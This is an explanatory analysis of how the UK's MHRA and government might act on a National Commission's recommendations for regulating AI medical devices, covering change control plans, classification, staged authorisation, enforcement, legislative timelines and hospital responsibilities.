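The MHRA-FDA Pioneer Programme, announced in June, is a more practical link between the two agencies. Each will have a liaison officer for the other, and by October the MHRA was recruiting its own, to work in Washington. The agencies will share science and coordinate on new problems, including AI, but each will still make its own decisions, so a British manufacturer can't assume that a method the FDA accepts will also satisfy the MHRA.

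The same release mentions new regional partnerships, including with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, but says only that they complement the Airlock. They could help the MHRA monitor devices in use, which it cannot do alone because monitoring requires hospitals' data and staff time. Willing partners can supply both for a trial, but to make monitoring routine across the NHS, the plan would have to give the same tasks to hospitals that have not volunteered.

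## What is the guidance on changes to AI devices due in December 2026?

The draft guidance on changes to AI-enabled medical devices is the first regulatory document due under the timetable. The MHRA had not published it by 6 December 2026, but a draft law from May and a workshop the agency held in February give a fair idea of what it will contain.

### When a change counts as significant

A manufacturer that wants to change a device already on the market must first decide whether the change is significant. If it is, and the device's class requires an approved body, that body may have to reassess the device before the new version is released. According to *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, software changes under the present rules trigger an assessment of significance and require re-certification.

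Many changes do not require re-certification. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* treats bug fixes as minor. It treats a change as significant if, for example, software that used to need a user's input now makes the decision itself. For further detail, it refers manufacturers to guidance from the Notified Body Operations Group, a European body. That guidance dates from 2014 and covers all types of device.

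Great Britain has no formal guidance on what counts as a significant change to an AI device, as the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* acknowledges. ABHI, a trade association for British health technology companies, complained in its evidence to the MHRA that the rules on changes to adaptive AI "lack specificity". In its view, the rules do not show companies how to apply the distinction between a fixed algorithm and one that keeps learning.

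The gap matters because of retraining. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) distinguishes models that stay the same once on the market from those that retrain, in batches or continuously, and warns that small changes in data or model can have dramatic effects. Suppose a company retrains its model every three months. If every retraining counts as significant, the company faces four reassessments a year and will probably retrain less often, even when the old model is getting worse. If none does, nobody outside the company checks the new versions before patients depend on them.

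The cost of re-certification falls on companies in the higher classes. Makers of most Class I products judge their own changes.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission had asked for a way to authorise changes to a device in advance. According to HTN's account of its report, the Commission argued that as devices become more adaptive, identifying and assuring changes before sale will be increasingly impractical under the current framework. In its press release of 6 October, the MHRA promised "a new approach to managing changes" but did not name it.

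The guidance will very likely use the predetermined change control plan as its model. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would write such plans into the law for software, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). One aim of the February workshop was to support future guidance on these plans. Burges Salmon's *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now* lists clear guidance on what the plans should contain among the recommendations from AI Airlock Phase 2.

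The guidance may still go further than these plans. A manufacturer can only plan for changes it foresees, and the Commission worried, among other things, that changes will become harder to foresee. techUK asked for faster pathways for low-risk updates within a device's intended use, which could cover unplanned updates. Some delegates at the workshop also favoured a targeted review, between no review and a full reassessment. If the MHRA offers only the change control plan, the present rules will still apply to unforeseen updates.

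### How a predetermined change control plan works

The manufacturer begins by listing the changes it expects to make, in enough detail for an outsider to assess them. For example, it might write, "We will retrain the model every six months on new images from adult patients, taken with the same types of scanner." A statement such as "We will improve the model" is too vague to approve.

The company then sets out how it will test each change, including the test data, the measures of performance and the pass marks. It has to fix the pass marks before it sees any results, because a company that has already paid for a new model will be tempted to find a reason to release it. This part should also cover how the company numbers released versions, what it tells users about them, and when it would go back to an earlier one.

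The third part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer explains the expected benefit of each change, what could go wrong and how the tests would detect it. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted the assessment to follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, but noted that some loss of performance may show up only in real clinics.

Under the draft regulations, an approved body would have to approve the plan, which would then form part of the device's technical documentation. Latham & Watkins explain that the manufacturer could then make any change within the plan's scope without full re-certification. It would still have to run the tests it had promised. The approved body would check the method once, in advance, and rely on the manufacturer to apply it.

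Delegates agreed that a change to the device's intended purpose, or one that raises its risk class, should fall outside any such plan. They were less sure about much of the rest:

| Change | View at the MHRA's workshop |
|---|---|
| More training data from a population already validated | Could be non-significant, depending on the validation |
| Refining the written instructions given to a language model | Lower risk; may fit within a plan |
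| Extending use from adults to children | Probably significant; needs reassessment |
| Moving from professional to lay users | Widely seen as significant |
| Reducing human oversight | More likely to be significant, but no agreed classification |
| Replacing the underlying language model with another version | Outside a plan in most cases |
| Any change the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor | Should not be eligible |

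The row on replacing a language model could make these plans much less useful. Many new medical products run on a general-purpose model from another company, and these suppliers release new versions every few months and retire old ones. A manufacturer might plan all its own changes and still need a full reassessment when its supplier withdraws a model. Delegates also worried that suppliers could change a model without the manufacturer being able to see the change.

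Testing is harder for these products too. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes an exercise in which NHS England helped to try out a change control plan on a tool that uses a large language model. The workshop's example was NHS Safe Summarisation, which condenses patient records for clinicians. Such a tool can summarise the same record differently each time, so one accurate summary is little evidence that it is reliable. The manufacturer has to measure how often the summaries contain invented information, leave out something important or stress the wrong point. It could use a second AI system to mark the summaries, but that system might miss the same errors as the first.

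### A worked example: the retrained X-ray reader

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company sells software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, and its approved plan allows it to retrain the model on new images from adult patients. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it on X-rays from 1,000 patients with confirmed cancer, 800 of them aged 50 or over and 200 younger. The main measure is sensitivity, the share of patients with cancer whom the software flags. The company must also test specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom the software does not flag, on a separate set of healthy patients.

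The company retrains the model, mostly on images from a screening programme for older smokers, and gets these results:

| Measure | Current version | Retrained version | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 87.6% | 90.4% | 87% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, aged 50 or over | 88% | 93% | 85% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, under 50 | 86% | 80% | 85% | Fail |
| Specificity | 91% | 91% | 90% | Pass |

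The new version finds 40 more cancers in the older group and 12 fewer in the younger one, a net gain of 28. Older patients make up most of the test, so the gain in their group hides the younger group's loss in the overall figure. If the only pass mark had been an overall one, the company could have released this version and truthfully advertised it as more sensitive.

Under the current plan, the company cannot release the retrained version, and the existing one stays in use. It can retrain again with more images from younger patients and repeat the test, preferably on fresh X-rays, since a model tuned repeatedly against one set of images may do well only on those. It cannot lower the floor to 80%, because that would change the plan, or release the new version only for patients over 50, because that would change the device's intended population.

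Under the plan, the company can't use the shortcut to release this update, and someone could fairly object because the update finds more cancers. The company can still take the new version to its approved body for an ordinary reassessment and argue that the gain is worth the loss. This seems to me the right rule for a regulator to set, because when an update does better for one group of patients and worse for another, someone other than the seller should decide whether to release it.

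With 200 patients, a measured sensitivity of 86% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 80% to 90%, so even the current version may be below the pass mark. The plan should state whether the measured figure or the lower end of that range has to clear the pass mark. Using the lower end is safer but needs far more patients.

British data may not include those patients. DeepX AI, which attended the MHRA's workshop, makes a tool that helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for cancer, but UK datasets contain few images of darker skin. Reliable performance in every group might require ten times as much data as the UK can supply. DeepX wanted change control plans to include an agreed way to close such gaps as data becomes available. Foreign or artificially generated images could help, but it is not yet clear whether regulators would accept them, and delegates warned that artificial images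 can amplify existing bias.

### The American model and the joint principles

The NHS credits the FDA with developing the change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The FDA asks for the same three parts described above: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The modifications should be few and specific enough to test, and should keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer will generally need to make a new submission to alter an authorised plan.

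The FDA also expects the manufacturer to say whether updates will be automatic and whether every site will get the same version. The second point matters to hospitals because, if a company tunes its software separately for each one, good results in Leeds are weak evidence that the version in Cardiff works well. The British draft would be more useful if it covered versions that differ between sites.

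The main difference is who approves the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it as part of the application to sell the device. In Great Britain, approved bodies would review it, and two of them could reasonably disagree about whether a six-point drop in one group is tolerable. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the British guidance therefore has to be precise enough to keep several independent organisations consistent.

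The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans in October 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, covering specific changes within set limits. It should also be risk-based, evidence-based, transparent to users, and written with the device's whole life in mind. When it announced the principles, the MHRA said the aim was to reduce the burden of reassessment after certain changes. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* still presents them as guiding principles, and they contain no pass marks or templates.

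Companies want the British guidance to stay close to US guidance. Delegates at the workshop asked the MHRA to make international alignment an explicit objective, so that manufacturers do not have to prepare duplicate submissions. If the MHRA adopts the same three parts as the FDA, a company with an FDA-authorised plan could probably reuse much of it, although a British approved body would still need to approve the resulting plan.

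### Many small changes

The main objection to these plans is that a series of approved changes, each harmless on its own, can add up to a different device. In another invented case, a plan lets each update lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the previous version. Six updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90% to 84% and still pass every test. The approved body would have allowed this drop by approving the plan, though it would not have agreed to it outright.

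A good remedy for drift in measured performance is to compare each new version with the one the approved body originally assessed as well as with the last one. The company in the example would then fail by its second update if the plan allowed a total loss of only one point. Delegates wanted plans to state how manufacturers will track successive updates and when the combined effect requires reassessment. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers in its guidance to consider the cumulative impact of all their planned changes. If the drift emerges late, a company that can restore an earlier version could also do that, though delegates pointed out that a hospital may struggle to return to working without the software at all.

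This remedy works less well when the device is meant to expand in scope. Eye2Gene, which analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases, may need to cover new genes as scientists discover them. A test set from 2026 would gradually cover less of what the software does. The developer could update the test set, but then a change in the score might come from the new test rather than the software.

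The over-reliance that the Airlock pilot identified is even harder to detect. Small changes to an output's wording, and then to its place on the screen, might gradually lead doctors to accept it without much thought. Delegates suggested watching for shorter review times or less feedback from users, but a doctor may also review faster because she has become better at it. The delegates did not agree on when a much-updated product becomes a new one, and I doubt a single number could settle it.

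### Why guidance can come before the law

The MHRA can issue guidance without a vote in Parliament. Its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap* says that most of the changes in that earlier programme did not need legislation, and that much of the work would be explaining what existing requirements mean for software and AI. Guidance on significant change fits this description because manufacturers already have to judge whether a change is significant.

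Guidance cannot remove a legal duty, however, and the 2002 Regulations do not yet formally provide for change control plans, although the MHRA supports them. Latham & Watkins expected the amending regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to come into force in June 2027, if Parliament approves them. That would give manufacturers about six months to draft their plans, and approved bodies the same time to work out how to assess them, before the new route has legal force. If the regulations are delayed, companies could prepare plans from the guidance but could not rely on them to avoid re-certification.

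The regulations were also written before the Commission reported. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, noted in June that any new rules for healthcare AI would need to fit with them. If the MHRA wants an approach to device changes that goes beyond what the regulations allow, it will need a further amendment, not just guidance.

The draft may be revised, and the MHRA has given no date for the final version. A company that redesigns its testing around the draft risks having the pass marks or boundaries change later. It can reasonably start on work that almost any version would require, such as collecting results by patient group and keeping old models ready to restore.

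The treatment of Class I software may also stay unclear for longer than the rest. Latham & Watkins expect most medical software to remain in that class under the draft regulations. An approved body has to approve a change control plan, but most Class I products have no approved body, and their makers have no re-certification to avoid. Unless the guidance includes separate instructions for Class I products, it could leave out many of the AI products that worried the Commission. Some of these products may move into a higher class after the 2027 consultation on classification, and their makers would then need to know how to write a plan.

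The terms need clearer definitions. The MHRA's *Chapter 10 Software as a medical device* reports that people who answered an earlier government consultation suggested a legal definition of "predetermined change control". The government chose to define only "software" in the regulations and promised to clarify the other terms. In February 2026 the workshop's delegates were still asking for a glossary to explain terms such as "significant change".

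## Which reforms need consultation or new law, and how long does that take?

The MHRA can issue its guidance on changes without Parliament's approval. Several of the Commission's larger recommendations would alter manufacturers' legal duties, so ministers must consult the public and then get new regulations through both Houses. This took three years and nine months for the rules on post-market surveillance.

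The recommendations on regulation sort roughly as follows. Secondary legislation is law that ministers make under powers that an earlier Act gave them.

| What it needs | Who decides | Recommendations that probably belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or administrative action | MHRA | Managing changes to devices; more use of sandboxes; a better Yellow Card scheme; earlier contact between companies and regulators |
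| Consultation, then secondary legislation | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | The legal definition of a device; classification; a general route for staged authorisation; new duties to report performance; fines without a prosecution |
| A new Act | Parliament | Perhaps none of the device recommendations; possibly duties on hospitals, if ministers want shared responsibility to bind them in law |

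Some recommendations could start in the first row and move to the second. For example, manufacturers already have to monitor their devices after sale, so the MHRA could issue guidance on what a good report on an AI device contains, but it could not use guidance to demand reports more often than the law requires.

### Qualification and classification

Great Britain's classification rules come from a 1993 European directive written mostly with physical equipment in mind. Software counts as an "active" device, meaning one that runs on a source of power. An active device goes into Class IIa if, among other things, its maker intends it for direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital bodily processes, and into Class I if no specific rule covers it. Much medical software gives a doctor a score, a summary or a suggestion, and its maker can argue that this is not direct diagnosis. Tortus, a company in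 AI Airlock Phase 2, makes a voice tool that runs on a large language model. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists the tool as a self-declared Class I device.

The government has tried to fix this before. In 2021 it asked whether to adopt a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scheme sorts software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much the decision about care depends on the output. Category IV carries the most risk:

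| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that tells a doctor whether a scan shows a stroke would be in category IV, while an app that gives a physiotherapist background information about mild back pain would be in category I. The middle column is harder to apply because almost any useful suggestion could be said to drive the next step. Respondents asked for a definition.

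Of the 189 responses on this question, 82% favoured the scheme. The government decided to go ahead, noting that Great Britain was out of line with other major regulators, according to *Chapter 10* (2022), the software part of its reply. More than four years later, the scheme is still not in force. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* explains that the draft regulations of May 2026 revise the classification rules for devices in general. Qualio's *MHRA's 2026 devices reform*, a vendor's guide for manufacturers, says the draft adds a route for change control plans but otherwise leaves the software-specific provisions unchanged, reportedly because officials were waiting for the Commission's findings.

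The 2027 consultation will therefore probably reopen a matter that the government thought it had decided in 2022. There is a decent argument for reopening it, because the international scheme rates a product by its purpose without considering whether the maker will retrain the model or how well it works in a different hospital. HTN reports that the Commission wants a system that considers the device's lifecycle along with its clinical risks. Products built on general-purpose language models were also hardly an issue in 2021.

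The main drawback of a higher class for a manufacturer is that it can no longer approve its own product. It must hire an approved body, which audits the company's quality management system (its procedures for design, testing, complaints and so on) and examines evidence about the product. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate for a limited period and returns for regular inspections. Certification usually takes months and can take more than a year. A start-up with a new product has to pay its staff during that time while it has nothing to sell. It must also pay to re-certify significant changes.

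These costs would be higher for companies that sell only in Britain than for those that have been through an EU assessment. Great Britain still accepts devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The EU's current regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, so companies assessed under it have already paid for much of the work. Hill Dickinson warn that even the general changes in the May draft may move some devices to another class and add to their makers' obligations.

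Approved bodies could also struggle if many products moved to a higher risk class at once. The EU had this problem when its new regulation began to apply in May 2021. It gave makers of reclassified Class I devices extra time, which after several extensions now runs to the end of 2028. A British reform would need a transition period too, so a product already on the market might not have to comply until years after the new law took effect.

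Rather than move some products to a higher class, the MHRA could leave them in Class I and examine their evidence itself before hospitals start using them. This would spare companies the approved body's audit, but the MHRA would need staff for the work.

Changing the definition of a device needs more care than changing how devices are classified, because a product outside the definition is exempt from all the device rules, while the maker of a product in the wrong class must still report serious incidents. But if the new definition is too wide, it will cover harmless wellness apps and fill the MHRA's register with them. The consultation would be easier to answer if it listed real products and showed where each would fall under the proposed wording.

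### Staged authorisation

The L-plate comparison soon spread to the trade press, including Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The idea is older than the Commission. In 2021 the government proposed an "airlock classification rule", which would have temporarily treated software with poorly understood risks as high-risk, with monitoring and restrictions, until better evidence came in. The sandbox that the MHRA now runs has a similar name but is separate from this proposed legal rule.

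Of 163 responses, 60% supported the rule, 14% opposed it, and the rest were undecided. Many supporters wanted more detail, and the UK government said it would work on the idea and perhaps consult again.

The MHRA has since tried early access on a small scale through a pilot, the Innovative Devices Access Pathway. In the pilot, it could grant an Unmet Clinical Need Authorisation, which allowed controlled use of a product that had not been fully assessed. At the end of July 2025, it published plans for a further early access service (MHRA, 2025). When ministers promised in October 2026 to "explore" staged pathways, the government had already consulted on one version and piloted another.

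The Commission's version would have roughly three stages. At entry, the maker would need enough evidence to justify limited use, and a hospital would have to show that it had the staff, systems and governance to use the product safely, which the Commission calls AI readiness. During supervised use, the hospital and the maker would collect evidence and apply extra risk controls, such as having a doctor check every output or keeping to an MHRA limit on the number of patients. Finally, the maker would submit this evidence for full authorisation, and the restrictions would end if it was good enough.

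The amount of evidence needed depends partly on statistics. Suppose a cancer-detection tool may advance once the hospitals are 95% confident that it misses fewer than one cancer in 20. Even a tool that misses none would have to find about 60 cancers in a row, because a tool that missed one in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. If one patient in 100 has cancer, finding 60 cancers means testing about 6,000 patients. If the limit is one missed cancer in 100, the figures rise to about 300 cancers and 30,000 patients. Any missed cancers would raise these numbers.

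Three hospitals could probably manage the first test for a common cancer, but not the second. Neither test would be practical for a rare disease. For some products, the government will have to either accept more uncertainty or keep them in the supervised stage for years.

Withdrawing a product that fails is hard because someone would have to find the patients it had already assessed and recheck their results, and the hospital would have to manage without it. The most common failure may be that the maker never finishes collecting the evidence, and the hospital keeps using the product because it seems to work. Medicines regulators have seen this problem with accelerated approval, where companies have sometimes completed the promised trials years late. An expiry date on each supervised authorisation would deal with it, since the permission would end unless the maker could justify an extension.

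Without early access, patients may miss out while a good product waits. A regulator can also learn only so much from stored images and controlled trials about how software will perform in a busy clinic. If the product has to be used on patients before anyone can know how well it works, starting in a few well-prepared hospitals seems better than starting in all of them. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* says the early-access route could also give British patients "world-first access" to promising models.

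The worry is that the first patients carry a risk so that later ones can benefit. In 2021, opponents of the airlock rule replied that makers should understand and control the risks before sale. They also pointed out that devices already reach patients faster than medicines do. According to the MHRA, members of the public told the Commission's researchers that they wanted regulation to keep pace with technology but also expected rigorous safety checks.

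Supporters can answer that a clinician would check the result, and that patients would be safer than if the product had gone straight into general use. I find this convincing for many AI products, because today they need only a Class I declaration by the manufacturer rather than a thorough assessment, so staged authorisation would add scrutiny. It is less convincing for products in Class IIb or III, which at present cannot normally be sold until an approved body has examined them.

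The government also has a reason to reform classification first, because a company that can lawfully declare its product Class I and sell it to every hospital in the country has little incentive to volunteer for a supervised "L-plates" period.

The 2002 Regulations already let the MHRA permit the use of an unassessed device in exceptional cases to protect health. That exception is narrow, so a standing route for promising commercial products would probably need new regulations.

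### Enforcement powers

The MHRA already has considerable powers on paper. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, it can serve a notice requiring a company to fix a breach, hand over information or temporarily stop supplying a product. It can also restrict or prohibit a dangerous device. Ignoring a notice or breaching certain provisions of the 2002 Regulations is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine or imprisonment.

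These powers suit an emergency or a serious crime better than an ordinary breach. If a company submits a safety report six months late, the MHRA can send a warning letter, which costs the company nothing, or prosecute, which would take a lot of time and might seem excessive to a magistrate. The Commission recommended financial penalties for manufacturers that break the law, which would give the agency an option between the two.

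The 2021 Act already outlines a scheme of civil penalties, which the MHRA could impose as an alternative to prosecution, but the scheme needs supporting regulations and guidance before it can work. If the scheme covers what the Commission wants, ministers can introduce fines through secondary legislation. If they want to punish conduct that is not yet an offence, they may have to create the offence first. Anything beyond the Act's limits would need a new Act.

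A £20,000 fine could close a start-up but would hardly affect a multinational, so linking fines to turnover would be fairer. The MHRA would also have to avoid discouraging honest reporting. The Commission wants manufacturers to report when a device's performance declines, but a company that expects to be fined for a decline may prefer not to look for one. It would be better to fine companies for hiding or ignoring a decline than for the decline itself.

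Some companies might welcome tougher enforcement, because a firm that pays for proper monitoring is at a disadvantage against one that skips it. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), by ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues more generally that much of the innovation people hope for depends on trustworthy institutions to evaluate and regulate AI.

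### How ministers change the 2002 Regulations

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 put EU directives into British law, and ministers used to amend the Regulations under the Act that governed the UK's membership of the EU. After Brexit, ministers needed a new power, which the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 gave them. The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care can now amend or add to the Regulations on listed matters, including the requirements for selling a device.

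The Act also limits how ministers may use this power. Their overriding objective must be to safeguard public health. They must consider the safety and availability of devices, and whether companies will see the UK as a good place to develop them. If a change may affect safety, they can make it only if they think the benefits outweigh the risks. For staged authorisation, they would have to weigh the benefits and risks for the early patients in particular.

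Ministers must hold a public consultation before they make the regulations. British courts expect ministers to consult while they still have an open mind, give people enough information and time to reply, and let the replies influence the decision. Having accepted the Commission's first recommendation, ministers can consult on how to carry it out, but should not treat the details as settled. The Commission's call for evidence is unlikely to be enough, because it asked about the framework in general rather than specific changes to the law.

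After the consultation, the government publishes a response, and its lawyers draft the regulations. It also notifies the World Trade Organization (WTO), so that other countries can comment on new technical rules that may affect their exporters. The MHRA (2026) notified the WTO of the current draft regulations on 8 May, and also invited companies, approved bodies, hospitals and patients to comment.

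Ministers then lay draft regulations before Parliament. A committee checks whether the draft is legally sound, and members of each House debate it, usually briefly and in committee. Both Houses must approve the draft, but neither can amend it. MPs can only reject it outright, which they very rarely do, so a hospital or company that dislikes one clause needs to persuade officials before the draft is laid. Once both Houses agree, a minister signs the regulations, which normally take effect some months later. They would apply only in Great Britain.

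### The post-market surveillance rules as a worked case

The current rules on post-market surveillance in Great Britain went through all these steps. The government consulted on them in September 2021, in the same consultation that covered software classification, and they took effect on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan for each device and review the evidence at set intervals, and they cut the normal deadline for reporting a serious incident from 30 days to 15.

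The last two columns below illustrate, rather than forecast, what would happen if a consultation on classification opened at the start or near the end of 2027 and then moved at the same speed.

| Step | Surveillance rules | Months since opening | If opened in January 2027 | If opened in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | September 2021 | 0 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
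| Consultation closes | November 2021 | 2 | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| Government responds | June 2022 | 9 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Draft regulations go to the WTO | July 2023 | 22 | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| Ministers lay the draft in Parliament | October 2024 | 37 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Minister signs the regulations | December 2024 | 39 | April 2030 | February 2031 |
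| Rules take effect | June 2025 | 45 | October 2030 | August 2031 |

Parliament took only about two of the 45 months. The longest delay was the 28 months between the government's response and ministers laying the draft. During that time, the government postponed its wider device reforms and decided to bring in the surveillance rules first. The country also held a general election. Another is due by August 2029, which falls in the middle of both illustrated schedules.

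The MHRA wants a modern framework for AI devices by 2030. At this pace, new classification rules would arrive in time only if the consultation opened in early 2027, and any transition period for existing products would run beyond the 2030 target.

The government could go faster. The 2021 consultation covered the whole of medical device law, while the one in 2027 may cover only software and AI. Officials can also reuse some of their 2022 work on classification. If they cut the 28-month gap to 12 months and everything else took as long as before, a consultation that opened in January 2027 would lead to new rules in June 2029.

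The process could also take longer. In *An update on our plans for med tech regulatory change* (September 2024), the MHRA said it was "well advanced" in drafting the next set of regulations, on requirements before sale. It published the draft 20 months later. Those rules came out of the same 2021 consultation. If they take effect in June 2027, as Latham & Watkins expect, they will have taken 69 months. At that pace, a process starting in January 2027 would end in October 2032.

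Neither staged authorisation nor fines has a consultation date, so their schedules cannot yet begin. Ministers could add both to the 2027 consultation and go through the process once. This would especially suit staged authorisation, because companies will want to know their product's class before they choose a route. However, the most contentious reform could then hold up the others. The UK government is currently updating the rules in increments, according to its *Implementation of the future regulations*. It could keep to this approach by consulting on all three reforms together, then laying separate regulations as each is ready.

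## What must the plan schedule for hospitals, staff and patients?

New risk classes and fines would change what manufacturers have to do, but most of the recommendations in the Commission's second and third chapters concern what happens once a hospital or GP practice has the product. Many of these could probably start without new law, so they could have early dates, but none of the dated commitments the MHRA announced on 6 October covers them.

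The MHRA gave every recommendation a first step, but the main one it publicised for hospitals, staff and patients was the promise to work with partners on patient engagement, redress and fair sharing of benefits. The plan needs to add dates such as these:

| What would change | Who would probably act | Date the plan needs to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals get tools to check whether they are ready for a product | DHSC and the other health departments | First usable version |
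| Contracts divide responsibility for risks | Manufacturers and healthcare providers | Standard clauses, and when new contracts must include them |
| Staff get better training in AI | Employers, professional bodies and regulators | Agreed content, and when staff will have completed it |
| Manufacturers get guidance on human factors | MHRA | Draft and final guidance |
| Staff and patients can report problems more easily | MHRA, with the NHS | Launch of the improved Yellow Card scheme |
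| Patients learn when AI plays a part in their care | Health departments and healthcare providers | A common policy, and its start date |
| Anyone can look up a device's safety record | MHRA | First public release |
| Injured patients have access to redress | DHSC, with health bodies | First meeting, and a decision on what to change |

The MHRA has published four explainers, for patients, health professionals, healthcare providers and industry. It tells patients that the recommendations could bring safer and fairer care, clearer information and more opportunities to raise concerns. It tells professionals that they could get better evidence about AI tools, clearer responsibilities, stronger training and easier ways to give feedback. On GOV.UK, the link to the web version for professionals is confusingly titled "Healthcare Providers", and the link for providers is titled "Healthcare Providers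 Explainer".

### Checks before a hospital uses a product

Hospitals already have to make some checks. In England, an NHS standard called DCB0160 requires an organisation that introduces health software to assess the clinical risks and keep a log of hazards, under the supervision of a clinician trained in software safety. Data protection law usually also requires a privacy assessment. *Accelerating AI in the NHS*, a guide by the law firm Capsticks, adds that healthcare providers must carry out robust due diligence.

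These checks apply to health software in general. The Commission wants the health departments to develop an "AI readiness toolbox" that hospitals would use to assess their own readiness for specific medical products. For software that reads chest X-rays, a hospital might have to confirm that the manufacturer tested it on the type of X-ray machine the hospital uses, and name the person responsible for noticing if it starts to miss cancers.

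According to HTN, hospitals would also share their approaches and risk controls, and in return could use a repository of what others had tried. This would probably help small GP practices most, because few of them have a software safety specialist. The repository needs to include failures, but a hospital may not want to publish a mistake that a patient's lawyer could read.

A hospital that assesses its own readiness has an incentive to declare itself ready when it badly wants a new tool. The Commission criticised a similar system, in which manufacturers declare their own products to be Class I. This incentive matters most under staged authorisation, where careful hospitals are supposed to make up for limited evidence about the product. *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe*, an opinion article in Digital Health, calls for more emphasis on accrediting institutions to use AI. Accreditation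 would be more reliable than self-assessment, but it would cost more, and hospitals with few spare staff would probably get it last. The government needs to choose between the two before any staged pathway opens.

### Monitoring a product in use

The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the professional body for doctors who interpret scans, particularly welcomed the support for monitoring. Its president, Stephen Harden, said that good monitoring would give doctors confidence in AI tools, and urged the government to act "without delay" (RCR, 2026). The college had contributed to the Commission's work, so its approval is not very surprising, but it is still useful because radiologists would have to do much of the monitoring.

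Some suppliers already monitor their products. Accurx, which makes a voice tool that writes clinical notes, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes every month and that clinicians sign off every note. A sample like this has to be large to catch rare errors reliably. If one note in 200 contained a serious error, a GP practice that checked 50 notes a month would find no serious errors in about 78% of months. It would have to check about 600 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

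One practice could hardly do that, but 12 practices using the same tool could if they pooled their results. Somebody would have to collect the results and decide when to warn other users. If the supplier did this, hospitals would depend on the company selling the product to tell them it was failing. The plan should name an organisation for this job, since the AI Airlock can test monitoring methods but cannot run them across the NHS.

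Many voice tools also fall outside the device rules, so better surveillance of devices would not cover them. In its guidance, the MHRA tells users of these tools to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment, which leaves the work to the hospital. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began researching the tools after patients reported that the tools were causing errors in medical records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying that researchers know how many minutes the tools save but very little about what the saved time achieves. Hospitals should therefore count errors and also check that the tools benefit patients.

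### Dividing responsibility by contract

The shared-responsibility model would give the manufacturer, the hospital and the clinician different duties. The Digital Health article describes a reasonable way to divide them. The supplier would manage the product's quality, keep the model up to date and quickly report safety problems to the regulator. The hospital or clinician would have to understand how the tool fits into daily work and check that it performs well there.

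The contract would record what each side agrees to do. For example, the manufacturer might have to give the hospital a week's notice of an update, and the hospital might have to tell the manufacturer before replacing a scanner. The Commission hopes clearer contracts will prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

A small practice can't negotiate much with a large software company, so it may have to accept whatever division of risk the company's contract offers. Standard clauses from the DHSC would help. Clinicians and patients are also not normally parties to the contract, so they might be unable to enforce it.

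If a hospital signs a five-year contract in January 2027, before the standard clauses exist, it may go without them until January 2032. The plan could include quick publication of interim clauses, or a request that hospitals add a right to renegotiate to any contract they sign in the meantime.

### What would change for staff

The Commission found that healthcare professionals need clarity on their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). The hardest question is what a doctor should do when she disagrees with the software. If she makes the wrong choice, a patient may ask why she ignored a tool that the hospital had bought to help her, or why she accepted its answer instead of using her own judgement.

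Training can help her to decide. A general course could explain that software may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data, but she also needs to know which patients this product handles badly. Medical schools and professional bodies can teach the general material. The manufacturer and the hospital have to teach the product-specific part, and teach it again after each important update. The RCR has promised to support doctors' training in AI. The plan still needs to state who will train nurses, pharmacists and GPs, and when those staff will have time for it.

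Training won't make up for a badly designed product. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use equipment in practice. For example, if software shows 60 warnings in a shift and 58 are false, a nurse may start to dismiss them without reading them. The manufacturer can fix this more easily than the nurse can. The MHRA can write this guidance itself, so it has little reason not to set a date for it.

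In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, also called for patients and professionals to have "easy routes to raise concerns". A nurse in England who sees a device fail may currently need to both record the incident in the NHS's own system and send a Yellow Card to the MHRA. A busy nurse may do only one, or neither. It would help if the plan set a date by which a single report will reach both organisations.

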